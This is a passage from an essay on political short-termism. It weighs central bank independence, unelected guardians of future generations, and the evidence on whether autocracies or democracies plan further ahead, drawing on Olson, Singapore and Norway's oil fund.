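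Central banks have probably kept their independence mainly because a government that attacks it is penalised quickly. Investors who fear inflation demand higher interest rates within days. If a government borrows £300 billion in a year, a rate one percentage point higher adds £3 billion to the annual interest on that borrowing. Savers, pensioners and banks also lose from inflation, and they can vote or lobby. A central bank usually has a narrow goal that anyone can check, such as inflation of 2%, whereas a guardian of future generations may have an opinion on almost anything. A treaty also protects the European Central Bank's independence, and every EU member state would have to agree to change it.

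Even so, a determined leader can accept the penalty for interfering with a central bank. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021 and pressed for low interest rates. Inflation rose above 80% in 2022, but he won re-election the next year.

If a government closed a pandemic preparedness office, its borrowing costs would stay the same, and the saving would appear in the next budget.

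### Should unelected guardians overrule voters?

Offices with real power also face an objection of principle, because neither present voters nor the future people an unelected guardian claims to represent can remove that guardian. Nobody knows exactly what those future people will want, and they will surely disagree with one another. González-Ricoy cites the philosopher Anja Karnein's warning that officials could use the supposed interests of the future as an excuse to neglect people alive now. One Knesset member complained that Israel's commission had failed to separate presenting facts from deciding "what is good and what is bad".

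González-Ricoy answers that existing institutions need justification too, because they let present voters impose burdens on people who have no say. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient without consent if the treatment serves the patient's interests, and a guardian might claim authority on similar grounds. Other defenders of such offices point out that an elected parliament can always take back their powers. This makes an office more democratic, but it also brings back the commitment problem, since politicians can close an office because it annoyed them.

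The objection is convincing against a permanent veto but much weaker against a short delay or a duty to respond, because elected politicians still make the decision. Averchenkova and colleagues favour requiring governments to consider expert advice at important stages and to explain publicly any decision to reject it. The objection also matters less for catastrophic risk because, as Shulman and Thornley argued, better defences would benefit people alive now.

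### Do governments without elections plan further ahead?

Averchenkova and colleagues report no evidence that autocracies use their greater control over the state to take better care of the future. If elections were the root cause of short-termism, governments that do not face them should do so.

In 1993 the economist Mancur Olson suggested that a dictator who expects to rule for decades gains from letting the country prosper, because richer subjects pay more tax year after year. A dictator who fears a coup lacks this incentive. In a 1996 comparison of countries, Olson and three colleagues found that property rights, which encourage long-term investment, were more secure under long-serving autocrats than under new ones, and most secure in long-lasting democracies.

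The writer Roman Krznaric and the researcher Jamie McQuilkin ranked countries on how well they provide for future generations, using measures such as child mortality, education and carbon emissions. Democracies made up 21 of the top 25 countries, and autocracies 21 of the bottom 25. Wealth may explain part of this gap, since rich countries can afford better schools and hospitals and are more often democracies.

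Singapore is the usual counterexample. Its government has planned for the long term since the 1980s, and Jones and colleagues attribute this partly to the security of the ruling party, which has held power since before independence. They also mention the country's small size, lack of natural resources and sense of insecurity. Singapore holds elections, but the ruling party can expect to win them. Its record therefore suggests that secure leaders plan further ahead, which fits Olson's argument. It is weak evidence of what would happen if a country abolished elections.

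Democracies also differ greatly in how much debt they run up, how much they invest in education and how well they preserve their forests. González-Ricoy argues that elections cannot explain these differences, because all democracies hold elections. He cites research that links longer-term policy to proportional voting systems, open government and low corruption. Norway's elected governments have saved much of the country's oil revenue in a national fund since 1996, and a rule adopted in 2001 limits spending from the fund to roughly what it is expected to earn.

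Elections probably lead politicians to plan less far ahead in some cases, as the timing of political promises suggests. But abolishing elections would also remove a way to punish leaders who hide dangers, as Soviet leaders did after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.
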